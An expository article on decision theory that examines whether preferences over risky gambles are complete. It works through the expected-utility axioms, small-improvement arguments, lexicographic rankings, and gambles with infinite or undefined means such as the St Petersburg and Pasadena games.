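# Completeness of preferences under risk, and which risk criteria satisfy it

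## Gambles, preferences and attitudes to risk

In decision theory, an agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Completeness is a standard axiom of rational choice. It seems a weak requirement when the options are sums of money, since anyone who wants money can rank 50 against 60. It is more demanding when the options carry risk, because one gamble can have both the higher average payoff and the lower worst payoff, and the agent then needs a way to weigh the better average against the worse worst case. Some rules for ranking gambles can compare every pair, but others, including the dominance relations that economists use to compare investments, leave many pairs unranked.

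### Gambles

A gamble, also called a "lottery" or "prospect", is an option whose possible payoffs have known probabilities. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over payoffs, so a sure payment is also a gamble, with a single payoff of probability 1. Choice under risk differs from choice under uncertainty because the probabilities are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates uncertainty with a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. Weather statistics help, but the climber must still judge the chance of a storm on that particular day.

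Four gambles illustrate most of the theory. Gamble A pays 50 for sure. The other three each depend on a fair coin toss. B pays 20 or 100, C pays 30 or 70, and D pays 20 or 80.

The mean of a gamble is its average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its probability:

$$\mu = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

For B this is ½ × 20 + ½ × 100 = 60. The other three gambles all have a mean of 50. The variance measures how far the payoffs lie from the mean, as a probability-weighted average of squared distances:

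$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i p_i (x_i - \mu)^2$$

Both of B's payoffs are 40 away from its mean of 60, so its variance is 1600. The same calculation gives a variance of 400 for C, 900 for D and 0 for A. Deviations of the same size count equally whether they are above or below the mean, so the chance of 100 adds as much to B's variance as the chance of 20.

A gamble can be written as a list of payoffs and probabilities. When payoffs can be any number, economists generally use the cumulative distribution function instead, as *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Machina, 2008) does. This function, F(x), gives the probability that the gamble pays x or less. For A, F(x) is 0 when x is below 50 and 1 when x is 50 or more. For B, F(x) is 0 when x is below 20, one half when x is at least 20 but below 100, and 1 when x is 100 or more.

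On such a graph lower is better, because a lower curve means a smaller chance of getting that amount or less. B's curve lies above A's between 20 and 50, where A looks better, and below it between 50 and 100, where B looks better. The first gap has an area of 30 × ½ = 15 and the second an area of 50 × ½ = 25. The difference of 10 is the amount by which B's mean exceeds A's.

### Preferences

Nothing so far depends on who is choosing. Preferences do. The basic relation is weak preference, "at least as good as, for this agent", for which the usual symbol is ≿. The other two relations follow from it:

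- The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Y (X ~ Y) when both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X hold.

These definitions leave open that neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds, and completeness is the condition that excludes this.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists understand a preference as a judgement about which option is more desirable. This judgement explains the agent's choices but is distinct from them.

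Preferences are transitive when X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z together imply X ≿ Z. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, the agent should be willing to swap it for B, then swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. Each trade is in line with the agent's preferences, but the agent ends up with A again and less money. The argument assumes that anyone who finds X at least as good as Y will accept X in exchange for Y.

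### Utility and risk aversion

The oldest rule for ranking gambles is to compare their mean payoffs. Its most influential critic was the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, whose 1738 Latin paper reached most economists only in translation, as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). Bernoulli imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket's mean payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thinks the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If both judgements are right, no rule based only on the payoffs can give the ticket's value for everyone.

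Bernoulli's remedy was to average the utility of the money, meaning how much it matters to the person who gets it, and not the money itself. In modern terms, a utility function u assigns a number to every payoff, and the expected utility of a gamble is

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

An agent who maximises expected utility ranks gambles by this number. With u(x) = x the rule reduces to ranking by the mean.

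Bernoulli also proposed a logarithmic utility function. He assumed that a small gain dx adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the person's existing wealth x, so that du = b dx/x for some constant b. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had suggested the square root in a 1728 letter that Bernoulli reprints. On Cramer's function, 40 million ducats give twice the satisfaction of 10 million. Neither man tested his function against data, but both functions are used here as convenient examples of how an agent might feel about risk.

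Cramer saw that an expected utility is not yet a price. An average of square roots is not an amount of money, so Cramer squared it to turn it back into one. The result is what economists now call the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that an agent finds exactly as good as a given gamble:

$$CE = u^{-1}(EU)$$

With square-root utility, the expected utility of gamble B is (√20 + √100)/2 ≈ (4.472 + 10)/2 = 7.236. Squaring this gives 52.36, so an agent with this utility would accept any sure payment above 52.36 in place of B and turn down any smaller one. Gamble A pays a sure 50, which is less than 52.36, so the agent prefers B.

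For an agent with logarithmic utility, averaging the logarithms of the two payoffs and then exponentiating the average gives their geometric mean. For B this is √(20 × 100) = 44.72, so the agent prefers A.

| Gamble | Payoffs | Mean | Variance | Certainty equivalent, square-root utility | Certainty equivalent, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 for sure | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 20 or 100, equal chance | 60 | 1600 | 52.36 | 44.72 |
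| C | 30 or 70, equal chance | 50 | 400 | 47.91 | 45.83 |
| D | 20 or 80, equal chance | 50 | 900 | 45 | 40 |

A higher expected utility means a higher certainty equivalent, so each of the last two columns gives the full ranking for its agent. From best to worst, the ranking is B, A, C, D under square-root utility and A, C, B, D under logarithmic utility. An agent who ranks gambles by their mean puts B first and is indifferent among the other three.

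For every risky gamble in the table, both certainty equivalents lie below the mean, which indicates risk aversion. *Attitudes Towards Risk*, lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare in 2015, defines an agent as risk averse if, for every gamble, the agent weakly prefers receiving its mean for sure to taking the gamble. A risk-neutral agent is always indifferent between the two, and a risk-seeking agent weakly prefers the gamble. An expected-utility maximiser is risk averse exactly when its utility function is concave, meaning that the graph never falls below the straight line joining any two of its points. With gamble B and square-root utility, the sure mean of 60 has utility √60 = 7.746, while the gamble has expected utility 7.236, which is the height at 60 of the straight line joining the graph's points at 20 and 100.

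The logarithmic column is also never higher than the square-root column, and the same is true for any other gamble. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed that one agent's certainty equivalents never exceed another's, for any gamble, exactly when the first agent's utility function is an increasing concave transformation of the second's. The logarithm is such a transformation of the square root, because log x = 2 log √x. An equivalent test compares the agents' values of −u″(x)/u′(x), an index of how sharply the utility function bends at x. The index equals 1/(2x) for the square root and 1/x for the logarithm, so by this measure the agent with logarithmic utility is twice as risk averse at every level of wealth.

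Both functions belong to one family, x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where a larger ρ means more aversion to risk. A ρ of 0 gives risk neutrality, and a ρ of ½ gives square-root utility, up to a change of scale. At ρ = 1, the logarithm replaces the formula. Agents choose B if their ρ is below about 0.65 and A if it is above. So two risk-averse people with similarly shaped utility functions can disagree about this pair without either making a mistake.

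One simplification in the table deserves a warning. Its certainty equivalents treat the payoff as everything the agent will own. Bernoulli instead added each payoff to the agent's existing fortune before taking logarithms, and subtracted the fortune again at the end. For an agent who already owns w, gamble B is then worth

$$\sqrt{(w+20)(w+100)} - w$$

This equals 50 when w is 25. An agent with logarithmic utility prefers A if their wealth is below 25 and B if it is above 25. Bernoulli makes the same point with two gamblers who each stake 50 ducats on an even bet. He calculates that taking the bet is as bad as losing more than 13 ducats for a gambler who owns 100, but only a little over 6 for one who owns 200.

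### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Bernoulli assumed that people should value gambles by expected utility. Two centuries later, in their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from conditions on preferences alone. The modern version has four axioms. *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues, 2016) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the last of these, and that John Nash and Jacob Marschak were the first to do so.

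The axioms concern an agent's weak preference over all gambles on some finite set of outcomes:

1. **Completeness.** For any two gambles X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
2. **Transitivity.** If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
3. **Continuity.** If X ≿ Y ≿ Z, then some probability mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
4. **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

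The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

Machina sketches a proof that constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences, and gambles A and B can illustrate it. The worst outcome, 20, is assigned utility 0, and the best, 100, is assigned utility 1. By continuity, there is some chance of getting 100, and otherwise 20, that the agent finds exactly as good as 50 for sure. That chance becomes the utility of 50. It is about 47 per cent for the agent with square-root utility and about 57 per cent for the agent with logarithmic utility. Gamble B offers a 50 per cent chance, which is more than the first agent requires and less than the second does, so the first chooses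 B and the second does not.

Independence then extends the method to every other gamble by letting the agent replace each payoff with an equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes. This reduces the gamble to a single chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The construction relies on completeness because the agent must be able to compare 50 with every mixture of 20 and 100. Conversely, if expected utility represents an agent's preferences, those preferences must be complete, because expected utilities are real numbers and, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. So if an agent finds neither of two gambles at least as good as the other, no utility function represents that agent's preferences in the theorem's sense, even if those preferences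 satisfy the other three axioms.

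## What completeness requires, and how an unranked pair differs from a tie

Completeness comes first among the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A weak preference ≿ is complete on a set of options S if

$$\text{for all } X, Y \in S:\quad X \succsim Y \ \text{ or } \ Y \succsim X$$

The "or" is inclusive, because both halves hold in a tie. Since each half can hold or fail, there are four possible verdicts on a pair:

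| X ≿ Y | Y ≿ X | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| holds | fails | The agent strictly prefers X |
| fails | holds | The agent strictly prefers Y |
| holds | holds | The agent is indifferent |
| fails | fails | The pair is unranked |

Completeness rules out only the last row, an unranked pair, and a single such pair in S violates it. It requires nothing else, so an agent who is indifferent among all gambles has complete preferences, and so does an agent who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

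Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the last row a "preferential gap". In his example, a person choosing between an apple and an orange prefers neither but is not indifferent between them.

### Which options, and which ranking

The same rule can be complete on one set of options and incomplete on another. Suppose a rule compares gambles only when their means are equal, and ranks the one with the lower variance higher. It is complete on A, C and D, which all have a mean of 50, and ranks them in that order. Adding B, which has a mean of 60, makes the ranking incomplete because the rule cannot compare B with A, C or D. Removing options can never make a complete ranking incomplete.

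The expected-utility theorem requires completeness on a much larger set than the four gambles, including every mixture of 20 and 100. Someone may confidently prefer B, which gives a 50 per cent chance of 100, and still have no view about how 50 for sure compares with a 45 per cent chance of 100.

A separate problem is that a criterion with an unset parameter is a family of rankings rather than a single ranking. For example, with the utility functions x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is above 0, each value of ρ ranks all four gambles. Every value puts A above C, C above D, and B above D. But B ranks above A only if ρ is below about 0.65, and above C only if ρ is below about 0.90. The instruction "maximise expected utility with some positive ρ" therefore does not rank A against B until someone chooses a value for ρ.

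One could instead count X as at least as good as Y only when every ρ in the family agrees. This gives a single ranking, but an incomplete one, because B is unranked against both A and C. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) trace the modelling of incomplete preferences by agreement across a set of utility functions to the game theorist Robert Aumann. If the set contains only one function, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

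### The small-improvement test

In both a tie and an unranked pair, the agent strictly prefers neither option. Gustafsson points out that if every tie in an expected-utility maximiser's preferences became an unranked pair, with nothing else changed, the new preferences would be practically equivalent to the old ones. The distinction matters only if unranked pairs behave differently from ties. The usual proposal is that a small change to one option breaks a tie but may leave an unranked pair unranked.

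An agent with logarithmic utility who already owns 25 is indifferent between A and B. The agent strictly prefers A if it rises from 50 to 51, and strictly prefers B if A falls to 49.

Another agent is torn between square-root and logarithmic utility, and ranks one gamble above another only when both functions do. (The payoff is again assumed to be everything the agent will own.) The certainty equivalent of B is 52.36 under the square root and 44.72 under the logarithm, so this agent cannot rank B against any sure payment between those amounts. A sure 50 falls in this range, and so do 49 and 51.

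A small improvement to one option can distinguish an unranked pair from a tie. Suppose an agent strictly prefers neither A nor B, and A then gains 1. If the agent still has no strict preference, the original options were unranked rather than tied.

The idea goes back to a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. The philosopher Joseph Raz made it prominent in 1986 with the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable if neither is better and a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one.

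The size of the improvement matters. If A gains 3, the torn agent prefers 53 for sure to B, just as an indifferent agent would. So if the agent still has no preference after the improvement, the options were not tied, but if the agent now has one, the options may still have been unranked and the improvement too large to show it. Gustafsson stipulates that a pair is tied if every worsening of either option, however slight, would make the agent prefer the other.

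### Where transitivity enters

Let A⁺ be 51 for sure. The torn agent strictly prefers A⁺ to A, but has no strict preference between A and B or between A⁺ and B. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, then A⁺ ≻ A and A ~ B would imply A⁺ ≻ B by transitivity, but the agent does not strictly prefer A⁺ to B. So A and B are not tied, and since the agent strictly prefers neither, they must be unranked.

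Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, identify the exact part of transitivity that this reasoning uses. They also describe two related arguments, one in which A becomes slightly worse and one in which A changes without becoming better or worse. Each starts with an agent who has no strict preference between A and B.

| Change to A | The agent's other verdicts | What the argument needs |
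|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (A⁺) | A⁺ ≻ A, but not A⁺ ≻ B | If X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| Slightly worse (A⁻) | A ≻ A⁻, but not B ≻ A⁻ | If X ~ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| Different but equally good (A*) | A* ~ A, but either A* ≻ B or B ≻ A* | If X ~ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ~ Z |

Van Hees and colleagues illustrate the last row with a music lover who finds two Bob Dylan concerts equally good. She prefers the second concert to a Wagner opera, because Dylan sang a particular song that night, but she has no strict preference between the first concert and the opera. They prove that the argument in each row is valid exactly when the agent's preferences over the three options satisfy the condition on the right.

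An agent whose preferences are complete but not transitive can give the same answers. Suppose the agent strictly prefers A⁺ to A but is indifferent between A and B, and between A⁺ and B. Every pair is ranked, and the strict preferences don't form a cycle. A⁺ is also a best option, since the agent ranks it at least as high as A and B. The answers therefore show only that the agent's preferences are not both complete and transitive.

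*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) argues that the small-improvement argument counts against completeness only for someone who already has an independent reason to keep transitivity. Someone equally sure of completeness could use the same argument to reject transitivity instead.

There is, however, a reason to treat the two axioms differently here. The agent with two ties is open to a money pump, because it may swap A⁺ for B and B for A, then pay to get A⁺ back. Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, rules out such patterns by requiring that no chain of weak preferences lead back to its starting point if any link in it is strict. This condition is weaker than transitivity and does not presuppose completeness. Van Hees and colleagues prove that anyone who gives the answers in the test and satisfies it has incomplete preferences, although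 the proof does not settle whether the unranked pair is A and B or A⁺ and B.

They conclude that the test may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete. This conclusion assumes that Suzumura consistency is enough for rationality. Gustafsson would dispute that assumption, since he thinks money-pump arguments also count against gaps in an agent's preferences.

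### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

The test also assumes that agents know their own preferences. Suppose an agent's certainty equivalent for B is 51.50, but the agent knows only that it lies between 45 and 52. Asked to compare B with 50 for sure, and then with 51 for sure, the agent will report no preference both times, despite preferring B to each. The torn agent would give the same answers, but this agent's preferences may be complete.

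An agent might have a preference between A and B without knowing it. How plausible this is depends on what a preference is. If it is a hidden disposition that explains choices, the agent could easily be wrong or unsure about it. If it is a judgement about which option is more desirable, it is harder to see how the agent could have made it without knowing. When the probabilities are known, the agent has all the facts about A and B, so any ignorance must concern the agent's own attitude to risk.

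Amartya Sen's *Reason and Justice* (2016) separates "tentative" incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove, from "assertive" incompleteness, which remains after the reasoning is finished. Sen imagines a man who can prevent either the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, in which nobody would die, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking it through, the man may conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. Sen regards this conclusion as the result of completed reasoning. The small-improvement test cannot distinguish the two kinds of incompleteness, because the agent may give the same answers before and after reflection.

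Another explanation is that the comparison is vague. There may be no exact amount at which a sure payment stops being worse than B, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. According to the philosopher Ruth Chang, "better than" is vague if something in the phrase or the concept behind it makes it indeterminate whether one thing is better than another. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test fails to distinguish this indeterminacy from incomparability. In an unranked pair, it is false that A is at least as good as B and false that B is at least as good as A, whereas in a vague comparison neither statement need be simply false.

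Whether vague preferences violate completeness depends on the theory of vagueness. Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, which makes vagueness a form of ignorance. Others consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise, and count a statement as true if it is true on all of them. The torn agent's two utility functions could be two ways of making one vague attitude to risk precise. The square root ranks B above A, and the logarithm ranks A above B. Under both functions, one option is at least as good as the other, so on this second view the completeness axiom is true for this pair even though neither "A is better" nor "B is better" is true. The same two functions can therefore describe either an agent with a real gap in its preferences or an agent with a vague but complete ranking.

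Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par". Parity would be a positive relation rather than the absence of one, but it would still violate completeness as defined above, because neither of two options on a par is at least as good as the other.

### Choosing from an unranked pair

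An agent with incomplete preferences can still choose. Sen explains how by distinguishing two standards that coincide when preferences are complete. An option is "optimal" if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and "maximal" if the agent strictly prefers no other option on the menu to it.

Every best option is unbeaten. If preferences are complete, every unbeaten option is also best, because X is at least as good as Y whenever the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. If preferences are incomplete, a menu can have unbeaten options but no best one.

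When all four gambles are available, the torn agent has no best option, because A and B are unranked. Both utility functions put A above C and D, so A beats them. No gamble beats A or B, so the agent can reasonably pick either. Being unranked against one unbeaten option is not enough to make an option acceptable. C, for example, is unranked against B, but A beats it.

Sen applies the same reasoning to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot work out which of two haystacks is better, although either is better than starving. His earlier paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), gives the general reason why this matters, which is that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. They cannot follow a rule of choosing the best option when there is none or when they cannot find it in time. They can still follow a rule of choosing an unbeaten option,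 and any finite menu has at least one, provided that the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles.

### Telling indecision from indifference by choices

A single choice reveals little about whether a person's preferences are complete. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that an undecided person who has to choose between two options will take one of them, and that someone with complete preferences could have made the same choice. This might suggest that completeness is a harmless convention with no observable consequences.

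Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that it is not. An observer who sees choices from several menus may be able to tell when a person is indifferent and when the person is undecided. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, restate the idea behind their method. If X and Y are tied, they should compare in the same way with every third option Z:

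$$X \succ Z \iff Y \succ Z \qquad \text{and} \qquad Z \succ X \iff Z \succ Y$$

If neither of two options is strictly better and they fail this condition, the person is undecided between them. Suppose an observer watches the undecided person choose many times from menus of B and two sure payments, and the person at least sometimes takes each option that is not strictly worse than another on the menu.

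| Menu | What the agent sometimes chooses |
|---|---|
| 50 or B | 50 and B |
| 51 or B | 51 and B |
| 50 or 51 | 51 only |
| 50, 51 or B | 51 and B |

The first row by itself is consistent with indifference between 50 and B. The next two rows rule it out, because the agent always takes 51 over 50 but not over B. This applies the small-improvement test to the agent's choices, without asking it anything.

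The choices in the table also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, the standard test of whether choices could come from a complete and transitive ranking. Under this axiom, if a person sometimes chooses X when Y is available, they must also sometimes choose X from any menu that contains X and from which they sometimes choose Y. The agent sometimes takes 50 when B is available, and sometimes takes B from the menu of three. So the agent should sometimes take 50 from that menu too, but never does.

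Eliaz and Ok replace this with a weaker axiom. It requires X to be among the choices from a menu only if, for every option the agent chooses from that menu, the agent has chosen X from some menu containing that option. The agent never takes 50 when 51 is available, so the axiom does not require 50 to be among the choices from the menu of three. They prove that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they are the unbeaten options under some transitive preference, complete or not, in which two options are tied exactly when they compare the same way with every third option. Only one such preference fits any given set of choices.

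The method needs third options, so an observer who sees only choices between A and B cannot tell a tie from an unranked pair. It also treats every choice as deliberate. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a person who picks X over Y 99 per cent of the time. The method would classify this person as indifferent, but the person more plausibly prefers X and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for indifference or indecision to explain someone's varying choices.

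Researchers have also looked for signs of indecision other than varying choices. In the experiments in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021), people could select several options from a menu, and some could also put off choosing at a small cost. Danan relies on delay alone, counting a person as undecided between two options exactly when they strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either option now. An indifferent person might also postpone, since waiting costs nothing. To exclude this, Danan added a small payment for committing immediately, which should persuade an indifferent person but not an undecided one.

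## Why ranking by the mean is complete, and on which gambles it fails

Ranking gambles by their means is complete if every gamble's mean is a real number. The proof works for any rule that assigns a real number V(X) to each gamble X in some set and counts X as at least as good as Y when V(X) ≥ V(Y). Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so V(X) ≥ V(Y) or V(Y) ≥ V(X), and the ranking is complete. The ranking is also transitive, because if V(X) ≥ V(Y) and V(Y) ≥ V(Z), then V(X) ≥ V(Z).

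The same proof works for any rule that assigns each gamble a number. For example, a rule that scores gambles by their chance of paying exactly 70 is also complete and transitive. It ranks C first and ties the other three, and nobody would want to use it. So the completeness of the mean is not evidence that the mean is a good way to rank gambles.

On the four gambles, the mean ranks B first and ties A, C and D. These are true ties, since adding 1 to A would lift it above C and D. But a risk-averse agent with a strictly concave utility function prefers A to C and C to D, because the payoffs are more spread out in C than in A, and more in D than in C. Ranking by the mean compares all six pairs, but it gets three wrong for an agent with square-root utility and five wrong for an agent with logarithmic utility, who also prefers A and C to B.

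### A complete ranking that no numbers can represent

A ranking can be complete even if no rule of this kind produces it. Suppose an agent prefers whichever of two gambles has the lower chance of the worst outcome. If the chances are equal, the agent compares the chances of the next worst outcome, and so on. Such a ranking is lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

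A and C have no chance of paying 20, while B and D each pay it with probability one half, so A and C rank above B and D. A ranks above C because A has no chance of paying 30. B and D first differ in their chance of paying 80, which is one half for D and zero for B, so B ranks above D. The ranking is A, C, B, D, the same as under logarithmic utility.

This ranking is complete on any finite list of outcomes. If two gambles have the same chance of every outcome, they tie. Otherwise, the worst outcome on which their chances differ determines which gamble ranks higher.

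Four gambles are easy to number in order. The numbers run out when probabilities can vary continuously. Take the outcomes 20, 50 and 100. For each p strictly between 0 and 1, define two gambles:

- H(p) pays 20 with chance p, and otherwise 100.
- L(p) pays 20 with chance p, and otherwise 50.

The agent strictly prefers H(p) to L(p). If p is smaller than q, the agent also strictly prefers L(p) to H(q), which has a higher chance of the worst outcome. A rule V that represented these preferences would have to satisfy

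$$V(H(p)) > V(L(p)) > V(H(q)) > V(L(q))$$

So each p would have its own interval, from V(L(p)) to V(H(p)), and no two intervals would overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each p would have a different fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many values of p, so no such V exists.

This ranking violates the continuity axiom. The agent prefers 100 for sure to 50 for sure, and 50 for sure to 20 for sure. Continuity requires some mixture of 100 and 20 to be exactly as good as 50. Any mixture that could yield 20, even with probability one in a trillion, is worse than 50, and the only other mixture is 100 for sure, which is better.

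The ranking satisfies the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Independence holds because mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shrinks the difference in each outcome's probability by the same factor, so the same outcome still decides between them. An agent can therefore have complete preferences even if its attitude to risk can't be expressed by assigning a single number to each gamble.

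### Infinite means

A gamble with finitely many payoffs always has a finite mean. A gamble with infinitely many possible payoffs may not. The best-known example is the St Petersburg game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 with a die, and Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. In the modern version, the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. The mean is

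$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 + \tfrac18 \cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

Ranking by the mean places the game above any sure payment, although the game pays 4 or less three times out of four. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

The game's mean is infinite, and infinity is not a real number, so strictly speaking the game can't be ranked by its mean. The usual remedy is to add +∞ above all the real numbers and −∞ below them. Any two values on this extended scale are comparable, so the ranking is complete on all gambles with finite or infinite means.

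But some of the ties are plainly wrong. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game uses the same tosses as the St Petersburg game and always pays 1 more. Both have an infinite mean, so they tie, even though anyone who wants money should prefer Petrograd. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the St Petersburg game's mean also stays the same if every payoff is doubled, or if the game is replaced with a one-half chance of playing it.

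Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, take an infinite mean to show only that a gamble is worth more than any finite amount, and two such gambles need not be equally good. On this reading, the means alone do not rank Petrograd against St Petersburg. Whether the mean is complete on these gambles therefore depends on a convention about ∞, but Petrograd does not rank above St Petersburg under either convention.

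### Undefined means

Some gambles have no mean at all, not even an infinite one. The standard definition, which *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) states, splits a gamble X into its gains X⁺ and its losses X⁻, both counted as positive amounts:

$$E[X] = E[X^+] - E[X^-]$$

If only one of the two terms is infinite, the mean is +∞ or −∞. If both are infinite, the mean is undefined, because ∞ − ∞ has no value.

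The textbook example of a gamble with no mean is the Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + x²)). Its graph is a symmetric hump around 0, with tails that thin out so slowly that the gains and the losses each have an infinite mean. Cutting the distribution off at −M and M gives a mean of 0 for every M, by symmetry, but cutting it off at −M and 2M gives a mean that approaches about 0.22 as M grows.

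Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, constructed a game with the same defect, which they call the Pasadena game. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Weighted by their probabilities, the payoffs are

$$1,\ -\tfrac12,\ \tfrac13,\ -\tfrac14,\ \tfrac15,\ \dots$$

Added in this order, they come to ln 2, or about 0.69. Repeating one gain followed by two losses gives half that total, and repeating two gains followed by one loss gives one and a half times as much. Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms can be reordered to give any total, including +∞ and −∞.

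Nover and Hájek imagine that the payoffs are written on a stack of cards, which somebody drops and picks up in a different order. The game is still the same, but adding up the cards from the top may now give a different total.

The mean therefore cannot compare the Pasadena game with A, or with anything else. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers a choice between the game and 100 for sure, and concludes that someone who goes by expected value may choose either. The two options are not tied, since the mean cannot compare the game with 101 either. The mean also cannot rank the Pasadena game against the Altadena game, which pays 1 more whatever happens.

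Even a small chance of playing such a game leaves a gamble without a defined mean. If A carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a Pasadena game instead of the 50, its mean would be undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example by Hájek and Michael Smithson, in which a diner who gives the Pasadena game any nonzero probability can no longer use expected utility to choose between pizza and Chinese food.

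### Comparing differences instead of means

Colyvan's repair, relative expectation theory, is to take the difference between two gambles in each state of the world first, and average afterwards:

$$\sum_i p_i \,(x_i - y_i)$$

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are what X and Y pay in state i, and X is better if the sum is positive. For gambles with finite means, the sum is the difference between the means. Petrograd now beats St Petersburg by 1, and Altadena beats Pasadena by 1. The better gamble need not pay more in every state. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a variant of the St Petersburg game that pays 0.2 less than the original if the first toss is heads and 1 more otherwise, and it beats the original by 0.4.

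The method has two large gaps. It cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure payment, because subtracting a constant from the game leaves both the gains and the losses infinite. It also depends on both gambles using the same coin tosses. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham considers an Altadena game and a Pasadena game played with separate coins. The state-by-state differences then have infinite gains and losses, so their sum is undefined, even though each game's payoffs and probabilities are unchanged.

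Meacham closes this second gap by ignoring the states. He lines up each gamble's payoffs from worst to best and compares them position by position:

$$\int_0^1 \big(Q_X(t) - Q_Y(t)\big)\,dt$$

Q_X(t) is the payoff a fraction t of the way up X's list. In the comparison of B and A, the bottom half of the list contributes −15 and the top half 25. These match the two areas between their distribution functions and add up to the difference between their means. Under this method, Altadena beats Pasadena by 1 whichever coins the player tosses.

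Meacham's rule forbids a player from following the St Petersburg game with a fair bet of double or nothing, which is hard to accept because the bet looks fair after any particular win. The rule forbids the bet because it leaves the chances of winning 4, 8, 16 and so on unchanged, but turns the one-half chance of winning 2 into a one-half chance of winning nothing. Meacham accepts this result, arguing that the intuition in favour of such bets holds only in finite cases.

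### Giving the Pasadena game a value

Comparing a Pasadena game with a sure payment requires a different method. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposes valuing a gamble by its average payoff over many plays. For the Pasadena game, if the number of plays is fixed in advance and large enough, the average is almost certain to be close to ln 2. Easwaran calls this value the game's weak expectation. Ranking by weak expectation would put the Pasadena game below A and make the Altadena game worth 1 more than the Pasadena game.

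As Vallentyne and Lauwers explain, a gamble X has a finite weak expectation exactly when it meets two conditions. First, the probability of a gain or loss larger than x, multiplied by x, must tend to zero as x grows. Second, the mean of X with all gains and losses larger than x set to zero must converge to a finite limit as x grows. The Cauchy distribution fails the first condition because the product tends to 2/π.

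Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that a weak expectation may be a very poor guide to the value of a single play. The objection has force here because an agent choosing between A and one Pasadena game would play only once.

Other gambles have no weak expectation either. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a symmetric St Petersburg game, which wins or loses 4 with a chance of ¼ each, wins or loses 8 with a chance of ⅛ each, and so on. They assign every gamble an interval of values instead, and rank one gamble at least as high as another if the bottom of its interval is no lower than the top of the other's. This leaves gambles with overlapping intervals, such as 3 to 10 and 4 to 6, unranked. The symmetric game's interval runs from −∞ to +∞, so the game can't be ranked against any sure payment. They acknowledge that their principles leave some options incomparable.

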